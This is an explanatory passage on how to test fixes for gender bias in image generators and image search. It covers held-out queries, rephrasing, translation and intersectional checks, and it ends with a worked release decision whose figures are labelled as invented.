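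Telling a language model to favour men worked nearly as well as the automated search on the fine-tuned version. On the newer generator Flux it worked better, producing 81% men compared with at most 68% for the search, though there the researchers had used only one half-finished picture per continuation to reduce computing time. With DiffLens, only the search uncovered a strong skew towards men. A developer could therefore start with the simpler method and use the search only on repairs that pass. The search takes two to four hours for 100 prompts on a high-end graphics processor, and it needs access to the generator's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

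Plitsis and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned version further on the prompts they found. Prompts from the search then produced 47% men, compared with 71% for the version trained only on ordinary job prompts. But a prompt used in training can no longer show whether the repair works on new prompts.

### A test plan

Before tuning begins, the team should set aside some queries and not look at their results until the repair is finished. These should include jobs the team did not tune on, as well as new wordings for the jobs it did. If the team tunes on "nurse" and tests only on "a nurse at work", it learns whether the repair holds for a new wording, but not whether it holds for other jobs. If the team changes the repair after seeing the test results, it needs a new set of held-back queries.

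Some repairs pass this kind of test. In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) steer a generator's internal response to the prompt. They set up the method on one group of prompts and tested it on eight jobs in 13 new templates. For long descriptions, images from the generator SDXL had an average gap of 33 percentage points from an even gender split without the repair and 12 points with it. For prompts with several people on SANA, another generator, the gap fell only from 30 points to 16.

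Next, the team adds places, adjectives and settings to the queries, such as "bus driver Chicago", "experienced bus driver" and "bus driver at a depot". Adding a place can change the right reference, since Tokyo's bus drivers are a different workforce from Chicago's. *Newer Is Not Fairer* recommends at least three to five phrasings per job. It also reports that newer versions of Stable Diffusion are more sensitive to phrasing: the standard deviation of men's share across five phrasings rose from 9.6 to 13.3 points. But each phrasing had only 20 pictures, and for a job with 80% men, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of about 9 points. A team comparing phrasings should make at least 100 pictures for each one.

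Translating the queries can reveal further failures. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) tested five generators in nine languages and found that the skew varied between languages with no clear link to their grammar. With one generator, switching from French to Spanish increased the skew substantially. Native speakers should check the translations, because words like the German "Doktor" can mean a male doctor or any doctor. The team should also check that the pictures still fit the query. In languages that a generator had not learned, Friedrich and colleagues measured less skew, but the pictures often had little to do with the prompt.

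Queries that name a gender need a separate test. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, learned prompts often made SDXL draw the wrong gender when the prompt named one. They also barely helped with neutral prompts, where the more common gender's average share went from 83.3% to 82.8%. Gaintseva and colleagues avoid drawing the wrong gender by using a gate that turns the repair off when the prompt specifies a gender. When the prompt asked for a man, over 99% of the pictures showed one with the gate, compared with at most 73% without it.

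A picture may show the right gender and still be stereotyped. *Strike a POSE* (2026) tests this by generating pictures of a man and a woman in the same job from the same starting noise, so only the gender word can cause a difference between the pictures.

The team should then count combinations of attributes, because reducing bias in one can increase bias in another. *BiasConnect* (2025) describes a prompt for which making ethnicity more varied would skew the pictures further towards men. Bias can also depend on how many people are in the picture. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2025) asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of two people. Over 74% of the results showed gender bias linked to occupation, and male stereotypes were more likely than in pictures of one person.

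All these tests need repeating after each update to the model or, for a search engine, to the index of images. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion's releases had become slightly less biased over time, while models for art and animation had become more biased. The average can also improve while the results for one job get worse. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew more female teachers and social workers than earlier versions, but 98% of the pilots it drew were men, up from between 80% and 88%.

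### A release decision

The figures in this example are invented. A team has built a repair for job searches in an image search engine. It tuned the repair on 50 queries, held back another 200, and measured the absolute skew on pages of 100 pictures. A skew of 0 means equal numbers of women and men.

| Queries | Number | Skew before | Skew after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 50 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Held back | 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
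| All | 250 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The average over all the queries is (50 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.50) / 250 = 0.41.

The repair removed 92% of the skew for the queries the team tuned on, but only 17% for the held-back queries, where a typical page went from 80 pictures of one gender and 20 of the other to 75 and 25. The held-back figure is the better guide for jobs that the team didn't tune on, so reporting only the tuned queries would overstate how well the repair works for those jobs.

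The average of 0.41 also depends on how many queries of each kind the team happened to test. With 50 held-back queries instead of 200, the same repair would average 0.275. To estimate what users see, the team should weight the queries by how often people type them. If the tuned queries make up 90% of job searches, users see an average skew of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.095.

Pages drawn at random from a balanced pool would have an average skew of about 0.08. The tuned queries have a skew of only 0.05, which suggests that a rule sets their numbers directly. The team runs further checks to find out why the other queries hardly improved.

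| Check | Invented result | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old system again on the same day | Skew of 0.60 for both sets | New pictures in the index caused the improvement |
| Have people relabel the pages | 0.06 for tuned queries, 0.50 for held-back ones | A classifier's mistakes made the tuned pages look balanced |
| Count the suitable pictures in the pool | 45% women for both sets | The held-back jobs have too few pictures of women |
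| Reword the tuned queries | 0.48 | The repair covers the 50 jobs in any wording |
| Add places and settings, or translate | 0.49 | The repair recognises the job when other words or the language change |
| Search for "male nurse" and "female engineer" | 98% correct, as before | The repair overrides a gender that the user specifies |
| Count each combination of gender and skin tone | People with darker skin kept their share of both the women and the men | The repair improved the gender balance by removing people with darker skin |
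| Repeat after the next index update | 0.05 for the tuned queries | The improvement depended on one version of the index |

The most likely remaining explanation is that the repair recognises only 50 exact phrases. The team could release it for those searches if they state clearly that the repair covers no others. To repair job searches in general, the team would have to make the system recognise occupations in any wording, then test the new version on fresh queries, because they have already seen the results for the first 200.
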